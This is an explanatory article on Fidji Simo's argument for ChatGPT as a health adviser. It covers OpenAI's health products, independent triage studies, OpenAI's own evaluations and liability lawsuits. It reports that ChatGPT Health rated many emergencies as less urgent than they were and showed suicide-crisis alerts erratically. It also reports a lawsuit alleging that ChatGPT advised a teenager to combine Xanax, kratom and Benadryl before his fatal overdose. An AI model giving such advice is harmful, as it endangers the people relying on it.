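# Fidji Simo's case for ChatGPT as a health adviser, and its risks

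## What Simo argues, and what OpenAI built

ChatGPT Health was a separate space for health questions inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Users could link their medical records, Apple Health readings and similar information, which ChatGPT then used in its answers. OpenAI opened the space to a limited group on January 7, 2026. On July 23 it launched a redesigned version, Health in ChatGPT, to adults in the United States, which can use connected data in any ChatGPT conversation if the user permits it. People had been asking ChatGPT about their health long before either product existed, and the argument over both is whether a company should encourage the habit, and on what terms.

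Fidji Simo made OpenAI's public case for ChatGPT as a health adviser. She spent a decade at Facebook and then ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. She had been on OpenAI's board for a year when OpenAI (2025) named her CEO of Applications in May 2025. In that job she reported to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and ran the business and operational teams that bring OpenAI's research to the public. She went on medical leave in early April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026). On July 9 she announced that she would leave her full-time role and become a part-time adviser, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026).

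### The antibiotic

Simo published the essay *ChatGPT Health and what AI can do for a broken system* on the day of the January launch. It starts with her own experience about a year earlier, when she was in hospital with a kidney stone and developed an infection. The resident, a doctor still in training, looked quickly at her chart and prescribed the usual antibiotic. The nurse was ready to give it, but Simo asked for a few minutes.

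Simo had already uploaded many of her medical records to ChatGPT because of a chronic illness, and she now asked it whether the antibiotic was right for someone with her history. ChatGPT flagged that the drug could reactivate a very serious infection she had had a couple of years before. Simo expected the resident to push back, but the resident was relieved and told her that the drug could have caused serious complications. The resident explained that she had about five minutes per patient on her rounds, and that the hospital's records were not organized in a way that made such a risk clear.

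*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Simo told the story again at the product's press preview. She also repeated it in a podcast interview with the physician Mark Hyman, where she identified the earlier infection as C. diff, a bowel infection that often follows a course of antibiotics, and added that ChatGPT had told her a safer drug would serve the same purpose.

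All this happened a year before ChatGPT Health existed. Simo used ordinary ChatGPT and collected the files herself, which she describes in the essay as a pain. Her case for the product is that other people should be able to get the same help without having to collect their files.

### Four faults in American health care

Simo goes on to name four things that are structurally wrong with health care, and gives AI a part in mending each.

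Simo writes that caseloads and paperwork leave doctors little time for patients and less for research, so they treat the symptom in front of them and miss its cause. She argues that AI can take notes for them, help catch diagnostic errors, and process more new research than any person could read. It can also explain medical information to patients in plain language and answer as many follow-up questions as they have. She cites the finding that nine in ten American adults cannot understand and use their own health information.

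As evidence that doctors want this help, she points out that their use of AI nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to the American Medical Association. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), a report from the same month, breaks down the figures. The share of physicians using AI for any purpose rose from 38 to 66 percent. The share using it for billing codes, charts and visit notes rose eight points to 21 percent, while the share using it to help with a diagnosis went from 11 to 12 percent. The survey therefore supports her on paperwork, but it showed almost no increase in the use of AI for clinical reasoning as of 2024.

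The next fault is fragmentation. Simo has seen more than twenty specialists for an illness that affects nearly her whole body, each looking at a handful of symptoms. Records sit in systems that do not connect. In 2021, only 16 percent of physicians fully exchanged and integrated electronic patient information. Few doctors have time for data from wearables, and few use genetics systematically. She argues that AI can read all of this together, which no part of the health system does today. Of the four points, the antibiotic story illustrates this one best, and the product addresses it most directly.

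Simo describes referrals, insurance rules, long waits and big bills as obstacles to care. She adds that an average of ten rural hospitals a year have closed or stopped offering inpatient care since 2010. AI "doesn't replace expert medical care", she writes, but makes it easier to get help when seeing a doctor isn't feasible. She says it can also find providers and explain insurance benefits. Her main figure is that seven in ten American health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours.

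That figure is weak evidence that patients can't get help elsewhere. OpenAI defines clinic hours as 8am to 5pm, so if questions were spread evenly around the clock, 62.5 percent would fall outside those hours, or 73 percent if weekends count as closed. People sleep for much of that time, so the figure does suggest that they ask many questions in the evening. The rural numbers are inconsistent. OpenAI reports more than 580,000 health messages a week from "hospital deserts", places more than half an hour's drive from a general hospital. But its state-by-state counts, which it labels as covering a sample month, add up to about 555,000. Either the table really holds weekly figures or the weekly total is about four times too high.

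Her last complaint is that medicine reacts to illness rather than preventing it. Food, sleep, exercise and stress matter a great deal, yet most people manage them alone, and insurance rarely pays for a trainer or a meal plan. Simo wants AI to be a daily companion that can check a restaurant menu against someone's dietary needs or help them get moving again when they are stuck at the gym. She gives examples of people using AI this way, but no evidence that the habits last or that anyone's health improves.

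### What she had claimed before, and what she added

Simo made a version of this argument before she started the job. In *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all*, Simo (2025) named health as the field where AI's breakthroughs excited her most. She wrote that AI could explain lab results, decode jargon, offer second opinions and help patients understand their options. It would "level the playing field for patients" without replacing doctors. She also already described an always-on companion that encourages good habits.

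The 2025 essay leaves out health records. Its remedy for the powerless patient is knowledge. Simo had hired a tutor from Stanford to teach her biology and genetics, and AI would now do the same for people who could not afford a tutor. By January 2026 the remedy is mainly data, gathered in one place where ChatGPT can look for patterns. The text no longer includes the promise of second opinions for patients, and the "second set of eyes" belongs to the clinician.

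Simo went much further in her conversation with Hyman, *How OpenAI Is Helping People Take Control of Their Health*, making claims that appear in neither essay. She said she had uploaded her whole genome, and ChatGPT had suggested drugs her doctors had not thought of, which "ended up really helping". It pointed out two or three tests missing from her records, and her doctor agreed that they should have the results. It attributed her five or so diagnoses to one underlying nervous system disorder. Every morning it sent her a summary of new studies and another of treatments that fellow patients on Reddit were trying. She predicted that giving people this kind of information would directly improve health outcomes, and hoped that within a year or so ChatGPT would tell users each morning what to do for their health without being asked.

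Suggesting a drug from a genome goes well beyond explaining a lab result and comes close to treatment, which OpenAI says the product is not for. Hyman was not a neutral questioner, because he is chief medical officer of Function Health, a lab-testing company whose results users can connect to ChatGPT. When he asked what had to go right, Simo spoke of trust, privacy, usefulness and the reluctance of some doctors, but did not mention wrong answers.

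### Testing the argument

The antibiotic story is a single case, and its good outcome depended on several things. The relevant records were already in ChatGPT. The patient had studied genetics with a private tutor and knew to question a routine prescription. The nurse could wait. Most important, the resident at the bedside could judge the warning in a minute or two and made the decision. If ChatGPT had been wrong, the resident would probably have said so, and the result would have been a short delay.

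Much of the benefit Simo sees in wider access comes at night, far from a hospital, or before anyone has decided whether a symptom is worth a visit, when nobody is on hand to check the answer. Her best story therefore supports AI as an extra check within medical care much more strongly than as a substitute when care is out of reach. The case for that second use has to rest on tests of accuracy. One success also doesn't show how often ChatGPT raises a false alarm about a suitable drug. And a hospital could also fix the fault the resident described, records that hide a known risk, in its own software.

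Simo told Hyman about a trial of a long COVID drug, run by a clinic she had opened. Some patients went from bedridden to fully functional, but the trial failed overall. She concluded that researchers must sort patients into better groups, and she may well be right. The result also shows that dramatic recoveries can occur in a trial that finds no general benefit.

Simo writes that three in five American adults had used AI tools for their health in the past three months, and that 75 percent of those users found them very or extremely helpful. Both figures come from a survey that OpenAI commissioned, and the text of the survey report gives neither the number of respondents nor the method. The 75 percent also measures satisfaction, and a patient may find a chatbot extremely helpful even when it has wrongly reassured them. Outside estimates of use are lower. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants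 for the general public*, a randomized study from 2026, cites surveys in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month. OpenAI's question covered a longer period and any AI tool, so the two numbers could both be right, but three in five is at the high end. In a January 2026 survey reported in EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI*, 84 percent of the people who used AI for health information used ChatGPT.

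Better support comes from patients and families with no tie to OpenAI. *Patients and Caregivers Leveraging AI to Improve Their Health Care Journey* (Schoening and Cotliar, 2026) describes how Mary Beth Schoening used ChatGPT when her husband went, within weeks, from playing a three-day golf tournament to crawling up the stairs. The MRI report on his patient portal was written for clinicians, so she removed the identifying details, pasted in the text and asked for a plain translation, the possible diagnoses, the treatments and the kind of specialist to see. The couple learned that he would probably need spinal surgery and should look for a neurosurgeon. Over the next several days she asked about two likely operations, had ChatGPT condense his scattered records into one page for his doctors and insurer, and drew up questions for the surgeon. The average wait for a physician's appointment in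 their city was 65 days. She believes the AI helped them work out what to do in days instead of weeks.

This is close to what Simo promises on time and fragmentation, and ChatGPT did not have to judge which drug to take. But this is one family's experience, and Schoening works in patient advocacy and AI. She compared ChatGPT's answers with those of Claude, a rival chatbot from Anthropic, and checked them against established health websites, which many users will not do. She cried on and off for two days after learning about the surgery at home, but she thought this was better than hearing the news in the surgeon's office, where they would have been too shocked to take much in.

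Other patients tell similar stories in Michigan Public's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026). Bethany Crystal found red spots on her legs, and ChatGPT told her to get an immediate evaluation for bleeding risk. Doctors diagnosed a rare autoimmune disorder, and she says she might otherwise have reached the emergency room too late. Burt Rosen, who has two kinds of cancer, uses ChatGPT-style tools to translate his test results before appointments, so that he and his oncologist can spend the time planning what to do next. *Generative AI as Third Agent*, a paper on the relationship between clinicians and patients, supports patient advocates' view that such tools can fill gaps in access and communication, partly because patients can ask questions in their own language and at their own level.

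People helped by a chatbot are more likely to tell a reporter about it than people who noticed nothing, and people harmed by one may never learn the cause. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told the same reporter about a patient whom an AI had advised to try ivermectin, a drug against parasites, for a testicular cancer that doctors could have treated. He still expects the benefits to outweigh the dangers, if they do not already. Much like Simo, he argues that the health system is failing and cannot meet people's needs without this kind of help.

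Together, these accounts reasonably support using AI to explain a report, assemble a medical history or prepare someone for an appointment. They provide little evidence of how often ChatGPT is right when a patient acts on its advice alone.

### From the January launch to the November updates

Karan Singhal, who leads health AI at OpenAI, told reporters at the press preview that preparations for the product had taken roughly two years, so the work began well before Simo arrived. Goldman reported that Nate Gross, a cofounder of the doctors' network Doximity, led the health strategy, and Ashley Alexander, formerly of Instagram, led the product. Simo told Hyman that OpenAI built it mainly because people were already using ChatGPT for health advice, and that her own experience had also played a part. She oversaw the launch, which Fortune (2026) counted among the main ones of her first year.

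According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), early users in the US could connect medical records through b.well, a company that links patients to their data at many providers. Early users could also connect Apple Health and several apps, including Function, MyFitnessPal, Weight Watchers, Peloton and Simo's former company, Instacart, which turned meal plans into shopping lists. Users of OpenAI's free and paid consumer plans could join the waitlist if they were outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI's help page *What is ChatGPT Health?* says that only Americans over 18 could connect medical records.

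OpenAI listed more modest uses than those in Simo's stories: understanding recent test results, preparing for an appointment, getting advice on diet and exercise, and comparing insurance plans. The company wrote that Health was meant to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." It expected to open Health to all users on the web and iOS "in the coming weeks."

That took 28 weeks and applied only to the United States. In the meantime, in January, while Simo was still in charge, OpenAI bought Torch, a startup that combined lab results, medications and recordings of doctor visits. Simo then went on leave. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over product strategy when her leave began. The wide launch came more than three months into her leave and two weeks after she had announced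 her advisory role, although the testing that shaped it had begun under her.

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the new version on July 23 for users aged 18 and over, on the web and iOS, on free and paid plans. The separate space had not worked well, since people with access to it had more than 70 percent of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. Health remained in the sidebar for connecting and managing data, but users no longer had to go there to ask a question. The list of direct connections was shorter than in January: Apple Health, records from supported US hospital systems, the clinic chain One Medical, and Function Health. Other apps could pass data through Apple Health.

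With Simo gone, Alexander made the argument to the press. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* quotes her making the same points about short appointments, scattered information and unequal access to care. OpenAI's executives also repeated that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment.

By then OpenAI was reporting that more than 300 million people a week asked ChatGPT health questions, up from 230 million in January, a rise of at least 30 percent in about six months. Both figures are OpenAI's own and count anyone who asks ChatGPT anything about health. Nearly all of the growth must have come from ordinary chats, because until July 23 only the limited test group could connect any data.

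OpenAI continued its updates in the fall. On November 16 it added features to ChatGPT for Healthcare, its separate product for health organizations, as described in OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. The following week the consumer version, which much of the press still called by its old name, ChatGPT Health, reached Android phones in the US. *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it also came to the desktop app and to Dots, an OpenAI assistant that can use connected data to send reminders and suggestions unasked. That is close to the proactive health agent Simo had described to Hyman, and it arrived four months after she stepped down. Users outside the US still had no release date, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026).

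## How accurate the advice is

Simo's case for ChatGPT when no doctor is available depends on triage, the decision about how urgently a person needs care. The options range from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing chatbots' triage, cites a survey in which 41 percent of Americans who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. A chatbot can under-triage by advising less urgent care than the person needs, which can delay treatment. It can also over-triage by advising more urgent care than necessary, which wastes patients' time and money and fills clinics.

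The evidence critics cite most comes from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested the product on January 9–11, starting two days after its launch. The team wrote vignettes, short patient cases like those used to test doctors, for 30 scenarios across 21 specialties. Each scenario had two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added lab values, vital signs or examination findings. The team ran each of the 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which produced 960 answers. The variants differed in the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether there was an obstacle such as lack of insurance.

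Three physicians, working independently and using published guidelines, judged how urgently the patient in each vignette needed care. Their scale had four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. They accepted only one level as correct for half the vignettes, and either of two neighboring levels for the rest.

On the vignettes with a single right answer, ChatGPT Health did well in the middle of the urgency scale and badly at both ends. It was right on 93 percent of the cases that could wait weeks and 77 percent of those that needed a doctor within two days. But it rated 52 percent of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 65 percent of the cases that could be managed at home as more urgent than they were.

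Some outlets got that last figure wrong. The abstract, which the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted, says the most dangerous failures were in non-urgent cases "(35%)" and emergencies "(48%)", but doesn't explain what the percentages measure. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) presented them as error rates. The study's supplement lists them as accuracy rates, and Pulse Today, a publication for British doctors, read the 35 percent correctly. The mistake barely matters for emergencies, where the accuracy and error rates are close, but it cuts the reported over-triage almost in half.

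Even so, the 65 percent over-triage rate is less serious than it sounds. It covers only four scenarios, and 31 of the 83 over-triaged answers concern a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, whom it is hardly reckless to send to a doctor.

When a friend or relative played the symptoms down, the odds of a changed recommendation were almost twelve times higher (odds ratio 11.7). In absolute terms, the share of changed answers rose from 3 to 13 percent, and only in the vignettes with two acceptable levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the journal's reviewers that only 21 of the 40 changes went toward less urgent care. Of the 480 answers to those vignettes, 462 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted.

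ChatGPT Health also showed its suicide-risk alert inconsistently, which is a fault however anyone grades its triage advice. The alert was supposed to direct people at high risk to the 988 crisis line. Across seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, it appeared in 41 of 224 conversations. In one scenario where the patient had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 conversations that described only symptoms and in none of the 16 that added lab results and vital signs. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts look more erratic than inverted, since the alert appeared in 17 percent of conversations where the patient had identified a method and 20 percent of the others.

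### The four vignettes behind the 52 percent

The emergency figure of 33 misses in 64 answers covers only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). Each condition had two vignettes, and each vignette had 16 variants.

One of the journal's reviewers objected that the design makes it look as if the team tested many more cases than it did. Changing details such as race and gender had little effect on the answers, so testing the 16 variants was more like asking the same question 16 times than seeing 16 patients.

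Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, blood oxygen was 93 to 94 percent, and carbon dioxide was high enough to suggest the lungs were starting to fail. ChatGPT Health typically noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

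The other five misses all came from the version of the ketoacidosis case that included lab results. ChatGPT Health identified the condition but cited reassuring values, such as normal potassium, and advised seeing a doctor within two days. When given only the symptoms, it advised the same patient to go to the emergency department every time.

After the reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right, although the team ran these cases more than two weeks later, possibly on a different version of the model. Including them would lower the miss rate to 17 percent. That would be no better an estimate of the real-life rate, because the figure depends almost entirely on which emergencies the researchers choose. The study does establish a serious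 failure in a common disease, since in January ChatGPT Health got one worsening asthma attack wrong almost every time.

### The same cases in other formats

The prompts were also unlike what a patient would type. They required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask a question first. According to Pulse Today, OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

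*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested that objection. The researchers ran the basic version of all 60 vignettes, without the 16 variants, through six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt, a rewrite in a patient's own words that allowed a free-text answer, and the same rewrite with the answer restricted to a letter. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the free-text answers on the four-level scale. The table shows how often the answers to the four emergency vignettes recommended less urgent care than the emergency department.

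| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six other models, original prompt | Six other models, free text (range of two graders) | Six other models, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with lab results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
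| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The graders put every free-text miss at "within 24 to 48 hours". Most of the misses were on the two symptom-only cases, where the models' advice was to be seen that same day, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a glucose or ketone reading was high. The scale has no level for "today", so the graders marked this advice one level too low. A patient who followed it would probably be fine. The physician who audited the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient necessarily belonged in the emergency department, though this was one doctor on the replication team against three on the original.

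The prompt format clearly has a large effect on the results, but it doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's failures. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health because OpenAI did not offer it in their region. With the original prompt, the six models they did test sent the asthma patient with measurements to the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health failed to do so 13 times out of 16 in Mount Sinai's tests. The format was the same, so part of the problem must lie in the product or the model behind it, which the Mount Sinai log lists as GPT-5 mini, a smaller model.

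Fraile Navarro and colleagues note that ChatGPT Health missed only one of the four emergencies in their basic versions. This makes it look close to the other models, partly by luck, because the basic version of the symptom-only asthma case was the only one of its 16 versions that ChatGPT Health got right.

Dropping the exam format didn't make the models more accurate overall either. Removing only the answer instructions left accuracy at about 81 percent, and the free-text rewrites scored 79 percent, compared with 82 percent for the original prompt. An earlier experiment by the same group, on a different set of cases, had suggested that dropping the format did help, but the group withdrew its general claim that natural conversation restores performance. The group could not test a real exchange. Sixty percent of the free-text answers depended on something the patient was to check or report,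 but the patient had no chance to reply.

Conditional advice can also be hard to follow. *CARE-Bench* gives an example in which a chatbot mixes self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, so that a lay reader can't easily tell what to do now. A doctor grading such an answer already knows which part matters, and so may rate it as safe without noticing this problem.

### Missed emergencies against false alarms

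Other chatbots make the opposite mistake, rating cases as more urgent than they are. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including three from OpenAI, on 112 psychiatric vignettes. Of the models' 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. The models under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5 percent, confidence interval 2 to 16 percent). They did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week, getting only 20 percent right.

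The models ranked the cases by urgency quite consistently. They differed mainly in where they drew the line between urgency levels, and those that missed fewer emergencies tended to raise more false alarms. A company can therefore reduce missed emergencies by making its chatbot more cautious, but this leads to more unnecessary visits, which could be a large number at ChatGPT's scale. A low miss rate is weak evidence of accuracy unless the false alarm rate is reported too.

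Three of the researchers work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings. Each model also received one complete message, typically more than 550 words long, which is a lot to expect someone in a psychiatric crisis to write.

Patients can't rely on the chatbot's confidence to spot the mistakes either. The models' reported confidence was high in all 23 missed psychiatric emergencies. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79 percent when it was right and 76 percent when it was wrong.

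### What happens when the public asks

All of these tests use cases that someone with medical training has already organized. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing stage, in which patients work out what is wrong with them and what is worth mentioning, the "preformulation gap". Simo's claim is about people doing this at home, so the most relevant experiment compares ordinary people who use the chatbot with people who don't have one.

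*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an Oxford experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant read up to two of ten everyday scenarios, written as if they were happening to them. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind.

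When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2 percent of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

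In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with gallstone symptoms who did not say how severe the pain was, where it was or how often it came. The models' replies included a relevant condition in at least about two thirds of the conversations, but participants often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions, most of which were wrong. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage to the model in very similar terms, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

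The team collected its data between August and October 2024, so the models are old, and OpenAI has since withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Newer models would surely do better on the full scenarios. It is less certain that their users would do better, because neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how real people fared. The participants were also acting out an illness they did not have, and someone in actual pain might describe it better or worse.

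The result is evidence against the claim that a chatbot helps people decide whether to seek care. It has little bearing on whether a chatbot can explain a test report or help a patient prepare for an appointment, tasks where the patient can paste in the document. Lin's blog post for family physicians, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, lists both among the low-stakes uses where chatbots can help.

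### Whether connected records close the gap

OpenAI could answer that connected data will supply what patients forget. Robert Wachter, the San Francisco physician who expects AI's benefits to outweigh its dangers, agrees. In his *ChatGPT Health*, written in the week of the July launch, he says the product has addressed the Oxford concerns "nicely".

Wachter connected his hospital records to ChatGPT and asked whether he was on the best dose of his cholesterol drug. The answer drew on his past lab results, his doctors' notes and guidelines published that month. He then asked a harder question, whether he should take daily aspirin after a brief neurological event that had been difficult to diagnose. ChatGPT found the reasons against it in his records, a small bleed near the brain in 2023 and a lowish platelet count, and reached much the same conclusion as two expert physicians.

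This is a good result on a difficult question, and as in Simo's antibiotic story, the decisive fact was in the file. But Wachter is a physician, so he knew what to ask and could judge the reply, and neither question involved an emergency. He discloses that OpenAI has shown interest in supporting a documentary based on his book. He still tells readers with new chest pain, shortness of breath or weakness on one side to put down the phone and get help at once.

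Medical records can supply a forgotten diagnosis or drug, but not the location of a current pain, which the participant with gallstone symptoms left out. Nor can they help a person choose between two suggestions. They may also be wrong. OpenAI warns that a medication may remain listed after the patient has stopped taking it.

In the Mount Sinai study, adding lab values, vital signs and examination findings raised ChatGPT Health's accuracy from 55 to 78 percent. Nearly all of the improvement came from fewer false alarms, as over-triage of the home-care cases fell from 95 to 34 percent. The extra data did not help in emergencies, where under-triage rose from 47 to 56 percent. There were so few emergency cases that this increase may be due to chance, but the results do not support the idea that more data protects the sickest patients.

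Chatbots' advice may improve more from asking better questions than from having more health records. Andrew Bean, who led the Oxford study, told The Star that chatbots should draw out the details as doctors do, so that the burden doesn't fall on the user. OpenAI told The Star that its current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the version Bean tested. That addresses the right problem, but it doesn't show that people now make the right decisions.

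Sumant Ranji, who directs a center for diagnostic excellence at Wachter's university, reviewed the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies together in February. He concluded in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that patients should not, for now, use public chatbots for diagnosis or triage. He and Wachter disagree partly because Wachter was writing five months later about newer models. Ranji judges the tools by how they perform in real triage, which Wachter's test didn't cover.

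### OpenAI's evidence

More than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 sample answers for OpenAI, according to the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics, lists of what a good answer must contain, and uses these to grade its models. Its two main tests are HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, which has more difficult tasks.

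In its June announcement, OpenAI made three claims about GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users received in May. The first was that it matched OpenAI's slower reasoning models on the company's hardest health tests. The second was that a panel of physicians, in a comparison of 3,500 answers, rated the model's answers above those written by other physicians with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel also found that the model missed warning signs less often than those physicians did. The third was that the share of health answers in real use with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71 percent in two months. In July OpenAI added that every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, but it gave no scores.

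The comparison with physicians is the most impressive of these, and it suggests that today's ChatGPT writes better answers than the product Mount Sinai tested. But doctors don't normally work by writing to people they can't examine. The raters were also judging the text, and in the Oxford study users often failed to make good decisions even when the model's text was good. The 71 percent is a relative fall from a starting rate that OpenAI does not give, so it could mean a drop from 10 percent of answers to 3, or from 1 percent to 0.3. OpenAI designed and ran all of these tests itself.

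The independent studies tested older models than the two in OpenAI's claims. The newest OpenAI model in the replication and the psychiatric study is GPT-5.4. Some evidence suggests the advice could improve. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that a short instruction to reason like a frontline clinician brought GPT-5.4 to 88 percent on the Mount Sinai vignettes and GPT-5.3 Instant to 90 percent, the highest score in their study, though they ran this test only once.

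Researchers have begun to study real patients with other products. In a study funded by Google's parent company, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that no conversation met the study's safety criteria for ending it early, but the physicians had to correct or supplement up to six of them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients would have done just as well without the chatbot. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarizes a study of what patients intended to do, and what care they sought, after using an AI symptom checker. They were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. Simo's argument needs this kind of evidence,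 but these results come from a tool built specifically to check symptoms.

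## Who answers for harmful advice

A doctor who gives bad advice can be sued for malpractice or lose their license. OpenAI has no medical license, and when it launched ChatGPT Health it said the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment." Simo's essay, published the same day, opens with a treatment decision about whether to take an antibiotic that a resident had prescribed.

Simo's defenders can say that ChatGPT only prepared her to question her doctor, and that the resident judged the warning, made the decision and would have answered for the result. Critics can say that ChatGPT gave her personal medical advice, doing the work of a doctor or pharmacist when it checked a particular drug against her history and pointed to a safer one. They can add that a disclaimer elsewhere doesn't change that. Two Harvard students argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally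 Medical Devices* (2026) that OpenAI must follow the rules if it wants to "play doctor."

OpenAI's usage policies bar people from using ChatGPT for medical advice unless a licensed professional takes part, according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. OpenAI adopted that wording on October 29, 2025, ten weeks before the launch, according to one of the lawsuits described below. Simo's use at the hospital complied with this rule. Someone far from any clinic who asks at midnight whether to stop taking a drug would be breaking it, yet Simo's case for wider access depends on people like that.

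### What the plaintiffs have to prove

The lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice rely on four main legal ideas. Negligence means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. A product has a defective design if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Failure to warn means not telling users about dangers the maker knew or could have known about. Unauthorized practice of medicine means diagnosing or treating people without the license state law requires.

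The disclaimer protects OpenAI less against a design-defect claim than against a claim of failure to warn. California's design-defect rule covers foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, and OpenAI can hardly call medical questions unforeseeable when it reports that hundreds of millions of people ask them each week. On failure to warn, a court could still find the disclaimer too general or too easy to miss to be an adequate warning.

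### Turner-Scott: a fatal overdose

Leila Turner-Scott and Angus Scott sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco state court on May 12, 2026. Their son, Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student, had died of an accidental overdose on May 31, 2025. His parents say he asked ChatGPT questions he was afraid to ask elsewhere (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen's Fatal Overdose*).

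The parents allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise their son on drugs, but began suggesting drugs and doses to suit the experience he wanted after OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), they also allege that on the day of the overdose it recommended mixing Xanax, a sedative, with the herbal drug kratom, and told him he could add Benadryl. The parents blame OpenAI's written instructions for the model, in which, PPC Land reports, the company told it to "inform - not influence" on topics including drug use and to avoid sounding preachy. If they are right, OpenAI chose the behavior, which would make it a design defect rather than an isolated error.

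Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, says in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT did not give even a basic warning that the mix could be fatal. But Gizmodo reports that, according to the complaint itself, ChatGPT did warn that combining drugs like Xanax with sedatives or opioids could be dangerous. It allegedly also told him that Xanax could "smooth out" his high, and never advised him to get urgent help. The toxicology report found alcohol as well as Xanax and kratom, so OpenAI may dispute how much ChatGPT's advice contributed to the death.

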